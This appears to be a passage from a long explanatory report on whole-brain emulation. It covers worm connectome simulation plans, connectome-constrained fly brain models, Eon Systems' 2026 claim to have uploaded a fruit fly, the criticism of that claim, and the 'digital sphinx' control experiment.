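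These results are less damaging to the worm plan than they may seem, because its immediate goal is a working simulation. The simulated 6502 could run the games because its makers knew how its transistors behave and connect, even though the neuroscience methods couldn't explain the chip. The worm plan tries to collect the same kind of information about neurons. This is harder because, as Boyden and Körding note, there are only a few types of transistor, whereas neurons have many parameters to measure.

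The larger hope is that a working simulation would lead to an explanation, since researchers could run far more experiments on it than on living worms. The chip is a reason for doubt, because Jonas and Kording could run any experiment they wanted on it and the standard methods still failed to explain it. A simulated worm might let researchers predict the effect of removing a neuron but give them no simple explanation for it.

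The comparison with a chip has limits. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules like a chip's. If it doesn't, failing to find the hierarchy in a chip is a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on a worm. The worm could also be harder to explain than the chip without such a hierarchy.

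### From the worm to larger brains

The researchers don't expect to repeat these measurements in a human brain. A human cortical neuron can have around 10,000 inputs, which form about 50 million pairs. With one term per pair and the plan's other assumptions, the formula gives a recording time of about 140 years.

They hope to use the worm to learn how to predict a neuron's function from its structure and molecules. After measuring both in the same worms, they could look for rules that connect them, then apply these rules to preserved tissue from larger brains. Boyden and Körding suggest testing such predictions by removing an ion channel (a protein that lets charged particles through a cell's membrane) from both the model and a living worm, then comparing the results.

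This translation is still mostly a hope. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) note in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that imaging can now show which molecules are present at synapses, and that its cost is falling quickly. But they acknowledge that researchers have so far learned little from such images about how individual neurons and synapses behave.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

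Nobody appears to have announced funding for the full programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions* proposes an organisation to measure these functions in *C. elegans*, using much the same methods. But in September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that no focused research organisation for the worm existed.

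Existing recordings fall well short of what the plan requires. No public dataset covers 90% of the worm's neurons. One of the largest sets of recordings from moving worms, by Atanas and his colleagues, covers about 150 head neurons in roughly 60 animals. The sessions lasted 16 minutes each, or about 1,000 minutes in total, with 1.7 readings a second. The plan requires 15 times as much recording, with about six times as many readings a second and twice as many neurons, as well as stimulation.

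Some researchers are working on parts of the problem. *TWISP* describes a strain of worm designed for activating and recording neurons throughout the brain. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *3D optical reconstruction of whole-brain neuropeptidergic connectome in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a Stanford project that aims to map peptide signals with optogenetics and measurements of gene activity. The map could help fill the gap left by 10-second recordings. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's group, is trying to build a digital brain from detailed data on small animals, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*.

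Money for simulating the worm remains scarce. In May 2026, John White, who led the original mapping of its nervous system, gave the OpenWorm Foundation his share of a prize he won with three other scientists. It was the largest single gift in the foundation's history, according to *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* (Stephen, 2026).

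## Fly models built from the wiring diagram

Nobody has measured how every neuron in a fly affects the others either, but researchers have still built useful models of the fly's brain. In a connectome-constrained model, the modellers take the connections from a connectome and assume or fit the remaining values. Two such models, both published in 2024, made many correct predictions about neurons in living flies. This is surprising because the fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the whole worm.

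### From the larva to the whole nervous system

When Winding and colleagues began mapping the larva's brain, complete synapse-level maps existed for only three organisms, with at most several hundred brain neurons each. They chose a young larva because it has a rich range of behaviour and a brain small enough to image and trace in a reasonable time. Its brain structures also correspond to those of adult flies and larger insects.

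Modellers started simulating the adult fly brain before its wiring diagram was ready. In 2019, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* presented a network of 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses, but its connections were predicted from images of the neurons' shapes. The adult map by Dorkenwald and colleagues instead used synapses visible under an electron microscope. It also included cell types and predicted neurotransmitters for the neurons. Modellers need the neurotransmitter to decide whether a connection excites or inhibits.

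A map of the fly's brain alone leaves out its nerve cord. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. Researchers had mostly mapped brains and cords separately, and could match only a minority of these neurons between maps. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) maps both parts in one adult female and identifies which muscles and organs many of the neurons serve. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, said that earlier connectomes were "kind of a brain in a vat", according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

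The team simulated how signals would travel through this map to estimate each neuron's influence on the others. Sensory neurons had the most influence on neurons that control the same part of the body. Those in the pharynx, for example, mainly influenced the pharynx's motor neurons. Longer and weaker connections linked these local loops. Brain regions involved in learning and navigation had surprisingly weak connections to the neurons that control movement. These estimates are calculated from the wiring and still need testing in living flies.

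### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from an earlier release of the adult map. They used a leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron. Each neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back toward a resting level, and it fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations describe every neuron:

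dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage, and g is the input it is currently receiving. T sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τ how quickly the input fades. When a neuron fires, g in each of its targets changes by

w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites and negative if it inhibits.

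A neuron rests at −52 mV and fires when it reaches −45 mV. It then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. T is 20 milliseconds, τ is 5 milliseconds, and a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron. These values came from earlier models and recordings of flies, and are the same for every neuron. The researchers adjusted only the 0.275 mV value, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

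To fire from rest, a neuron must rise by 7 mV. Dividing 7 by 0.275 suggests that 26 synapses acting together would be enough, but this would be true only if each synapse moved the voltage immediately. In the model, a synapse changes g, which fades while the voltage is still catching up. If simultaneous inputs raise g by G, the voltage above rest after t milliseconds is

(G / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

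The voltage change peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 0.157 × G. Each synapse therefore adds at most about 0.043 mV, so about 162 synapses must act at once to make the neuron fire. Fewer are enough if the input continues. At 100 spikes a second, each synapse raises the voltage by 0.14 mV on average (0.275 × 100 × 0.005), so about 51 synapses can bring the neuron to its threshold.

Shiu and his colleagues used predictions of the neurotransmitter at each synapse to decide whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate. They treated the rest as excitatory, including the small share that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine.

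The riskiest assumption was that glutamate is inhibitory, because it can also be excitatory in flies and about 24% of the neurons use it. When the researchers made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, so a mistake about one transmitter can remove a basic feature of the fly's behaviour.

### Testing the model on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When the researchers activated sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired in every simulation, but it fired in only 1 of 100 after they randomly shuffled the connection weights. This is good evidence that the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

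They then compared the model with earlier experiments and with new ones, in which they activated or silenced neurons with light.

| Test | Prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar and trigger feeding movements | All ten respond to sugar; eight can activate MN9 | All ten do both |
| Activating each of 106 cell types in the feeding region | 11 lift the proboscis; 95 do not | 10 of the 11 did; so did 4 of the 95 |
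| Silencing neurons while flies taste water | Six types matter; five do not | Five of the six mattered; so did one of the five |
| Activating two groups of touch neurons in the antennae | One strongly activates the grooming neuron aBN1; the other does not | Both predictions were correct |

Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most of the 106 cell types in the screen had no effect. A model that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. Shiu's model was right about 101, or 95%, and found 10 of the 14 cell types that lifted the proboscis. Its accuracy on the predictions outside the screen was 84%. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and changing this number by 30% in either direction reduced the overall accuracy only to 85% or 88%.

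The most convincing successes are predictions that contradicted what biologists expected. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they couldn't override a strong taste of sugar. When the researchers then activated Ir94e neurons in real flies, the flies extended their proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar.

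Shiu's team also tested the same model on grooming. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activate the neurons aBN1 and aBN2, which activate descending neurons that make the fly clean its antennae. The team stimulated 147 of the touch neurons and silenced each of the most responsive neurons in turn. Apart from the descending neuron aDN1 itself, only three neurons reduced aDN1's activity by more than a fifth when silenced. All three belonged to types already known to be part of the circuit.

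The two groups of touch neurons in the table show why counting direct synapses isn't enough. The group that barely activates aBN1 has 78 synapses onto it, which by the calculation above would be enough to make aBN1 fire if the touch neurons fired 100 times a second. But they also activate three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. When these three were silenced in the model, the touch neurons activated aBN1. The researchers hadn't yet tested this explanation in flies.

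### What the brain model gets wrong

Some of the model's failures have clear causes. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend their proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it may work by removing inhibition from the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so there is no inhibition to remove.

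Another neuron type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and his colleagues suspected that it uses neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea needs to process these peptides, the effect on feeding was similar to that of silencing the neuron.

The model also leaves out gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and changes in internal state. The researchers don't expect its exact firing rates to be right, and mostly compare rates under different conditions. Their tests cover a small part of what a fly does, and the model has no body and can't learn. Eon Systems used the model in its 2026 claim to have uploaded a fly, but the model's success with feeding and grooming doesn't make it an emulation of the whole brain.

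### Training the unknown values

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, handled the missing values differently. They modelled the parts of the visual system that detect motion and trained the model to detect motion.

The fly's eye has hundreds of small units, and similar circuitry repeats behind each one. The researchers combined local wiring maps into a standard pattern and repeated it across 721 columns. The resulting model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 64 cell types. Its neurons use graded signals, as many neurons in the early visual system do.

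The strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a strength per synapse and a positive or negative sign. Every connection between the same two cell types has the same strength per synapse. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron are therefore twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a different cell type could be stronger than those ten. Each cell type also has its own resting voltage and response speed. Because neurons of the same type share these values, the network has only 734 unknowns.

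To find them, the researchers fed videos to the model's light-sensing neurons. A small additional network, the decoder, used the model's activity to estimate how each part of the image was moving. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted the unknown values to reduce the error in these estimates. The decoder received only one moment of activity at a time, so the fly network had to compare successive images to detect motion. The training used no recordings of neural activity, so the researchers could test the model against such recordings.

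The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that performed best with results from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, biologists already knew whether the neurons respond more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best version was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark edges. They made some errors, too; for example, the models that performed best on the task predicted the wrong response to brief flashes for a cell type called Tm4.

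The models also suggest how the circuit detects the direction of motion. T4c, a type of T4 neuron, responds to bright edges moving upward. It gets fast excitation from the centre of the part of the visual field it responds to, and delayed inhibition from above the centre. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Experiments on real flies support this mechanism.

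The model needed both the wiring and the training. With the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, it still predicted responses to brighter and dimmer light well, but it predicted poorly which neurons respond to which direction of motion. Training was not enough when the model had only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring between individual neurons.

But models with the same full wiring and training task still differed in how their neurons responded to motion. Some of the 50 trained models had T4c neurons that preferred upward motion, as real ones do (average task error 5.297). Others preferred downward motion (5.316), and a third group had no preference (5.357). So the group that preferred the wrong direction performed only about 0.4% worse than the group that preferred the right one. The choice of task also influences the predicted tuning, as the title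 of *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* (2024) indicates.

### When the wiring determines the activity

A connectome can leave a circuit's behavior undetermined, as a simple loop shows. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each passes on half of the signal it receives, multiplied by an unknown gain. If the gain is 1, a signal halves at every step and has almost disappeared after ten. If the gain is 2, the signal stays the same indefinitely, so the pair holds a lasting memory of its input, even though the wiring is identical in both cases. Recording one neuron for a few steps would reveal the gain, which you could then use to predict the other neuron's activity.

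Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. Each test used a "teacher" network, which stood in for a real nervous system, and a "student" network with the same connections but unknown properties for each neuron. They trained the student to match recordings of some of the teacher's neurons and tested whether it could predict the activity of the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from the larva's circuit for controlling movement and the other from the adult's circuit for tracking which way its head is facing.

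With the connectome and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the unrecorded neurons much better than chance, but it failed without the connectome. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Recording a modest number of neurons could therefore be enough even in larger brains, if thousands of neurons mostly follow a few shared patterns. The theory can also help researchers choose which neurons to record first.

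The preprint version, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, adds that wiring often isn't enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a specific task. The 50 models from Lappalainen's team show the same ambiguity. Those in which T4c prefers the correct direction also give the correct responses for two of its input types, Mi4 and Mi9. Recording one cell type therefore helps determine the activity of the others, much as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar would predict.

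Lappalainen's visual circuit also had some advantages, including sparse wiring, which his team tested using artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They rebuilt each network from its connections alone, then trained the copy on the same task. The typical correlation between neurons in the copy and the original was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. The fly model included some information of this kind, since the researchers knew the number of synapses in each connection.

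It can also be unclear which neurons a behaviour needs. In the preprint *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) examined a simulation of fly walking that earlier researchers had reduced to 148 neurons. Under a strict standard, they found no other circuit that worked as well with so few neurons. When they allowed twice as much loss of performance, other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also worked. The reduced circuit reportedly keeps the walking rhythm but no longer changes its frequency with the strength of the stimulus, so whether a few neurons are enough depends on what the simulation has to reproduce. The team didn't test the circuits in flies, so these results apply only to the simulation.

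### Did the worm help?

Collins argues in *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation* that small animals are stepping stones to emulating a human brain. The sequence runs from the worm through insects, zebrafish and small mammals to monkeys. Each animal should provide lessons for the next, and each success should persuade more scientists to support the work. Collins expects fairly steady progress from simpler to more complex animals, but acknowledges that it may not be completely linear.

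The fly models are evidence against a strict version of this view, that researchers have to finish simulating the worm first. They also drew little on worm simulations. Shiu's constants came from work on flies, and Lappalainen's training methods came from deep learning. The worm map did help by showing that a whole nervous system could be mapped, and later projects have made mapping much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

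The closest worm equivalent to Shiu's model is probably the simulation that Randi's team compared with its signal propagation atlas. That simulation also relied on synapse counts and inferred signs, but it did worse than guessing the average response. Several things could explain why such a similar method seemed to work in the fly and fail in the worm.

One possible explanation is that most worm neurons probably use graded signals, while Shiu's model treats every fly neuron as spiking. A spiking neuron affects others only when it reaches its threshold, so a modeller can ignore many small changes in voltage. But the neurons in Lappalainen's model don't spike, and it still made good predictions, so graded signals may make modelling harder but can't be the whole explanation.

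Knowing the signs of connections matters more. Shiu's results for bitter taste disappeared when his team changed the sign of glutamate, and Lappalainen's models also needed the correct signs. In the worm, you often can't tell the sign from the neurotransmitter alone. The fly has this problem too, at least with glutamate, but Shiu's simple rule was good enough for the circuits his team tested.

Lappalainen's team could give repeated cells of the same type the same values, so their model has about 2,000 connections for every unknown value. Worm modellers don't have this advantage. The main part of an adult worm's brain has about 2,190 pairs of neurons with chemical synapses, so a model with a separate strength for each pair would have three times as many unknowns as Lappalainen's, despite having far fewer neurons. Even left-right pairs of worm neurons, such as the salt-sensing ASE pair, can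 behave differently, so a modeller can't safely give both the same values. Repeated cell types don't explain Shiu's success, though, because every neuron in his model has the same properties.

The main reason is probably that researchers asked narrower questions about the fly. Shiu's team chose two circuits with known inputs and outputs and mostly asked whether a neuron would respond or whether silencing it would matter. Randi's team tried to predict the size of the response for every measured pair of neurons in the worm's head. Shiu's model might also do badly on that test. His team cites the worm atlas as evidence that signals outside synapses matter and expects its own model to do badly in circuits that rely on them.

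Flies suit narrow questions because biologists can activate many individual cell types and often know what behaviour to look for. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* (2025) lists single neurons or small groups that control turning, walking backward, landing and escape. The wiring may also help. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) calculates that activity in the fly's brain tends to stay within small, independent groups of neurons. If this is true in living flies, a model could get the feeding circuit right even if it gets much of the rest of the brain wrong.

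A fairer comparison would use the same kind of test in both animals. Researchers could activate each type of worm neuron, record whether the worm reverses, and score a model on its yes-or-no predictions. They could also measure the size of responses across much of the fly's brain and compare them with Shiu's predictions. Until then, the fly models' high scores don't show that the fly is easier to emulate than the worm.

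Some methods seem to carry over from the worm to the fly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that an earlier mathematical analysis of the worm's wiring gave results broadly similar to its own, including rediscovering known circuits. It also suggests that a type of whole-brain model already fitted to worm recordings could work for the fly. In the other direction, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's approach could help worm researchers choose which neurons to record next.

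## The 2026 claim of an uploaded fly and the experiment that tested such evidence

Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly's feeding and grooming circuits, is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to eventually emulate human brains. In early March 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video on X in which Shiu's brain model controls a virtual fly. The fly walks toward slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. A cloud of dots shaped like a fly's brain flickers beside it.

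Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Eon's chief executive, Andregg, went further on 8 March in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), describing "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He added caveats, including that the fly can't form long-term memories.

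The posts spread quickly. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) said "this is not a simulation", but noted that Eon hadn't published the work. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that Eon had released code for the two-year-old brain model but not for the new part, which connects the model to a body. Eon also said it planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

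### From dust to a clean antenna

Two days after Andregg's thread, Eon Systems published *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which explains how the fly works. The team had combined Shiu's brain model, the visual model by Lappalainen and his colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The brain and body exchange signals in a closed loop every 15 milliseconds.

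Grooming shows what each part contributes. As virtual dust builds up on the fly, the software activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads through the connectome. Some of it reaches aDN1, a descending neuron that makes real flies clean their antennae. The software uses aDN1's activity to trigger a ready-made controller, which moves the front legs over the antennae.

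| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Dust activates touch neurons | Experiments on flies identified the neurons; Eon chose how strongly to activate them |
| Activity spreads from the touch neurons to aDN1 | The connectome, with Shiu's assumptions about neurons and synapses |
| aDN1 triggers grooming | Experiments identified what aDN1 does; Eon chose how to convert its activity into a command |
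| The legs make grooming movements | A controller trained to imitate flies |

So the connectome determines whether the dust makes aDN1 fire, and how strongly, but it plays no part in computing the leg movements. Eon acknowledges that it chose the links between brain and body by hand and "somewhat arbitrarily".

Walking works in much the same way. The neuron oDN1 sets the fly's forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer it, and a slightly modified NeuroMechFly controller coordinates the six legs. In a living fly, around 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope. Eon's model includes none of these neurons. Feeding is a little closer to the biology because the software reads MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis.

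Eon compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a virtual fly, but a copy of the car would need the engine too. A fly's controls are also less separate than a car's. Eon cites evidence that activating one command-like descending neuron recruits many others, but its software reads only a handful of types out of more than 1,000 descending neurons.

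The 15-millisecond step is another simplification. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires only once or twice per step, so the software can estimate its firing rate only very roughly unless it averages over several steps. Eon says the step may be too slow for some behaviours.

The visual model does even less. Eon feeds its activity into the brain model but calls it "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. In the brain model, activating neurons that respond to looming objects also activates escape neurons. But Eon hadn't yet connected the escape neurons to the body, so the virtual fly wouldn't flee from a looming object.

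### Where the 91% comes from

Andregg didn't explain what "91% behavior accuracy" meant. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard who helped map the fly's brain and nerve cord, told The Verge that Eon didn't explain it in its technical post either.

The figure almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues, which Andregg cites in the same thread and which reports that 91% of the brain model's predictions agreed with experiments. If so, it measures the accuracy of predictions about the feeding and grooming circuits. It doesn't measure how well the virtual fly walks, finds food or decides when to stop and groom, because the model had no body when Shiu's team tested it.

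The result also can't easily be extended to walking. Shiu's team chose to study feeding partly because the whole circuit, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons, lies inside the mapped brain. Many other behaviours depend on descending neurons, which were incomplete in the map. Eon's fly uses these neurons to walk and steer. Sapkal and colleagues provided some separate evidence in 2024 when they used Shiu's model to identify neurons that regulate walking, but their work concerns particular neurons and doesn't provide an accuracy figure for a fly looking for food.

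Andregg wrote that the 91% shows "how much information is captured by the architecture itself". The 2024 experiments support a limited version of this claim for the two circuits they tested. The video adds very little to that evidence because Eon hasn't reported comparing the virtual fly's behaviour with that of real flies.

### What the critics said

Some of the strongest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation and had invited Shiu and Lappalainen to a workshop on validating brain models in 2025. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with a controller that already produces walking hides the brain model's mistakes. The controller turns even a noisy or badly timed signal from the brain model into a well-formed step, and a random signal could also produce something that looks like a fly.

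The foundation also objects that the virtual environment presents dust, food cues and food one after another. There may be only one sensible action at each moment, so a viewer can't tell whether the brain model is choosing between actions. The foundation adds that the flickering neurons in the video come from the visual model, while Shiu's model controls the body. A viewer would naturally assume that the flickering activity was moving the legs.

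*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes a similar argument with a simple program. If there is dust, the program grooms; if there is sugar, it feeds; otherwise it walks forward. Connected to the same controllers, it would produce much the same video. The brain model still contributes something, since it has to make aDN1 fire when the antennae are dusty. But the video isn't good evidence that the model's 140,000 neurons are modeled correctly if three rules could replace them without a noticeable difference.

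Fly researchers and other scientists mostly objected to the gap between the claim and the evidence. Bates, one of Shiu's co-authors in 2024, told The Verge that Eon should compare the virtual fly with real data using clearly defined measures. He added that "the fly does not fly". Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a systems neuroscience and AI lab at the University of Montreal, wanted a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work.

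Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's brain because it lacked details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. His criticism is slightly too harsh, because Shiu's model includes rough estimates of both. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics rather than of the living brain.

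Eon's technical post is much more cautious than Andregg's thread. In it, Eon acknowledges that the model largely omits learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Anders Sandberg, an Eon adviser who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, as saying that both what works and what doesn't will be informative.

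Andregg stood by his claim after The Verge told him about the criticism, saying "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept." On this view, Eon's fly is a low-level upload that later versions can improve. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that, by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon did anything with it, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring. The fly also doesn't meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of an emulation, because its connections can't change.

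In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agreed that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers at the University of Washington posted a preprint about a deliberately wrong model. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes connecting the wiring of *C. elegans* to a simulated fly and training the combination to walk. Bing Brunton and her team had begun the project in December, but she wrote much of the preprint on a flight to a conference, in response to Eon's video. She and her colleague John Tuthill already knew about Eon's plans because the company had approached them in early 2025 about working together.

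The model has three parts. The worm network contains all 302 neurons, which use graded signals instead of spikes. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the sending neuron's neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. In the March preprint, Brunton and colleagues count 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons and 140 motor neurons.

The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how those angles are changing. The researchers mixed these signals at random and sent them to the worm's sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally senses. A neuron that detects smells in a worm might therefore receive a mixture of knee angles.

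At the other end, an artificial network called the motor decoder converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 42 commands that turn the leg joints. The decoder first compresses the activity into 16 numbers. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies. Training changed only the decoder, not the worm's connections or the random mixing of the sensors.

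The sphinx walked, and Brunton and her colleagues describe its joint movements and leg coordination as highly realistic. They support this with a video and example plots comparing its leg angles with those of real flies, but give no overall measure of error. They also say that the model is scientifically meaningless. A worm has no legs, and we can learn nothing about how either animal moves from the activity of the worm's simulated neurons.

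### How the wrong brain can produce the right steps

The decoder needs the positions of the legs to produce walking. The worm network receives signals from the legs and passes them on in scrambled form, and the decoder can learn to unscramble them.

Suppose two leg sensors report the values s₁ and s₂, and the correct command to a joint is s₁ − s₂. One network might turn these signals into

m₁ = s₁ + s₂ and m₂ = s₁ − s₂

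The decoder can then simply copy m₂. A network with different wiring might produce

m₁ = 2s₁ and m₂ = s₁ + s₂

Here the decoder has to learn m₁ − m₂, which again equals s₁ − s₂. The leg moves identically in both cases, although the wiring is different. A decoder can be trained to produce the same movement from any network that preserves enough information about the sensors. This fails if, for example, both outputs equal s₁ + s₂, because the decoder then can't recover s₁ − s₂.

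The real sphinx is more complicated, since its neurons respond nonlinearly and their activity carries over from one moment to the next. It also loses some information, because 148 sensor readings feed into only 82 neurons, and the decoder then reduces their activity to 16 numbers. But a walking fly's joints move in a repeating, coordinated pattern, so 16 numbers are evidently enough.

Brunton and her colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. Their idea draws on reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a complicated network untrained and train only a decoder that reads its activity. They didn't run the sphinx with a random network or shuffled worm wiring, so they haven't tested this argument.

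This is the main weakness the reviewers identified when eLife published the work on 17 August 2026. The journal judged the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but said it needed more extensive analysis and a better description of its methods. One reviewer asked for controls that replaced the worm wiring with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. The same reviewer noted that Eon had disclosed so little that Brunton's team had to choose its own target. The August version had not been revised and included no reply to the reviews.

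The missing controls matter because the worm's wiring may have helped move the legs. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and two reviewers suggested that the decoder might be using rhythms from the worm circuit. Brunton's team attributes the simulated worm neurons' rhythmic activity to signals from the stepping legs. The team could test this by cutting off those signals and seeing whether the neurons still oscillate.

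One of these reviewers also asked whether the method would work for less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. The sphinx only walks, and nobody has shown that a worm's wiring can make a simulated fly find food or decide when to groom.

### What this means for Eon's fly

Unlike Eon's system, the sphinx has a decoder that learned to control each joint. Eon used existing controllers and set the links between brain and body by hand. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's technical post mentions it only as an alternative to choosing the links by hand and as part of another fly model that Eon didn't use.

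This difference makes the walking in Eon's video even weaker evidence. The sphinx's decoder had to produce leg movements from neural activity, whereas Eon's controller already coordinated the legs and took only a speed and a direction as input. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

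A example with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a brain model is broadly accurate. An accurate model would produce lifelike walking 95% of the time, but an inaccurate one would still do so 90% of the time because the controller generates most of the movement. Seeing the fly walk would therefore raise your estimate only to about 21%. If the model instead passed a test that accurate models pass 90% of the time and inaccurate ones pass 10% of the time, your estimate would rise from 20% to about 69%.

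But Eon's fly also turns, grooms and eats at suitable moments, and the sphinx doesn't test whether a wrong brain could manage this. The wiring probably matters here, since sugar almost never activated MN9 after Shiu's team shuffled the connection strengths. Eon's fly would probably still be able to walk if its brain were shuffled in the same way, but it would rarely eat.

Even this comparison may favour the real wiring, because Shiu's team chose the strength of a synapse to make the real circuit respond to sugar. A stricter test would adjust this value separately for each shuffled network. Eon could similarly adjust the links between brain and body, then count how many shuffled flies still reached the food, groomed and ate in the right order.

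### Tests that could tell the difference

Researchers have already run most of the useful tests on brain models without bodies, but no one has yet published results of these tests on Eon's fly or the sphinx.

| Test | Brain model alone | Brain model with a body |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the wiring | Shiu and colleagues found that feeding almost always failed | An eLife reviewer requested it for the sphinx; no published result |
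| Replace the brain with a few rules or random signals | Not applicable | Critics of Eon suggested both; no published result |
| Silence neurons and compare with living flies | Shiu's team did this for feeding | No published result |
| Make predictions, then do the experiment | Shiu's team did this for taste and touch neurons | Eon suggests predicting what descending neurons do; no published result |
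| Compare internal activity with recordings | Lappalainen and colleagues compared the visual model with 26 studies | No published result |

*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* had already compared a simulated fly brain with a version whose connections were shuffled in 2019. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the sphinx shows why researchers who combine connectomes with deep learning should ask whether a random connectome could do the same.

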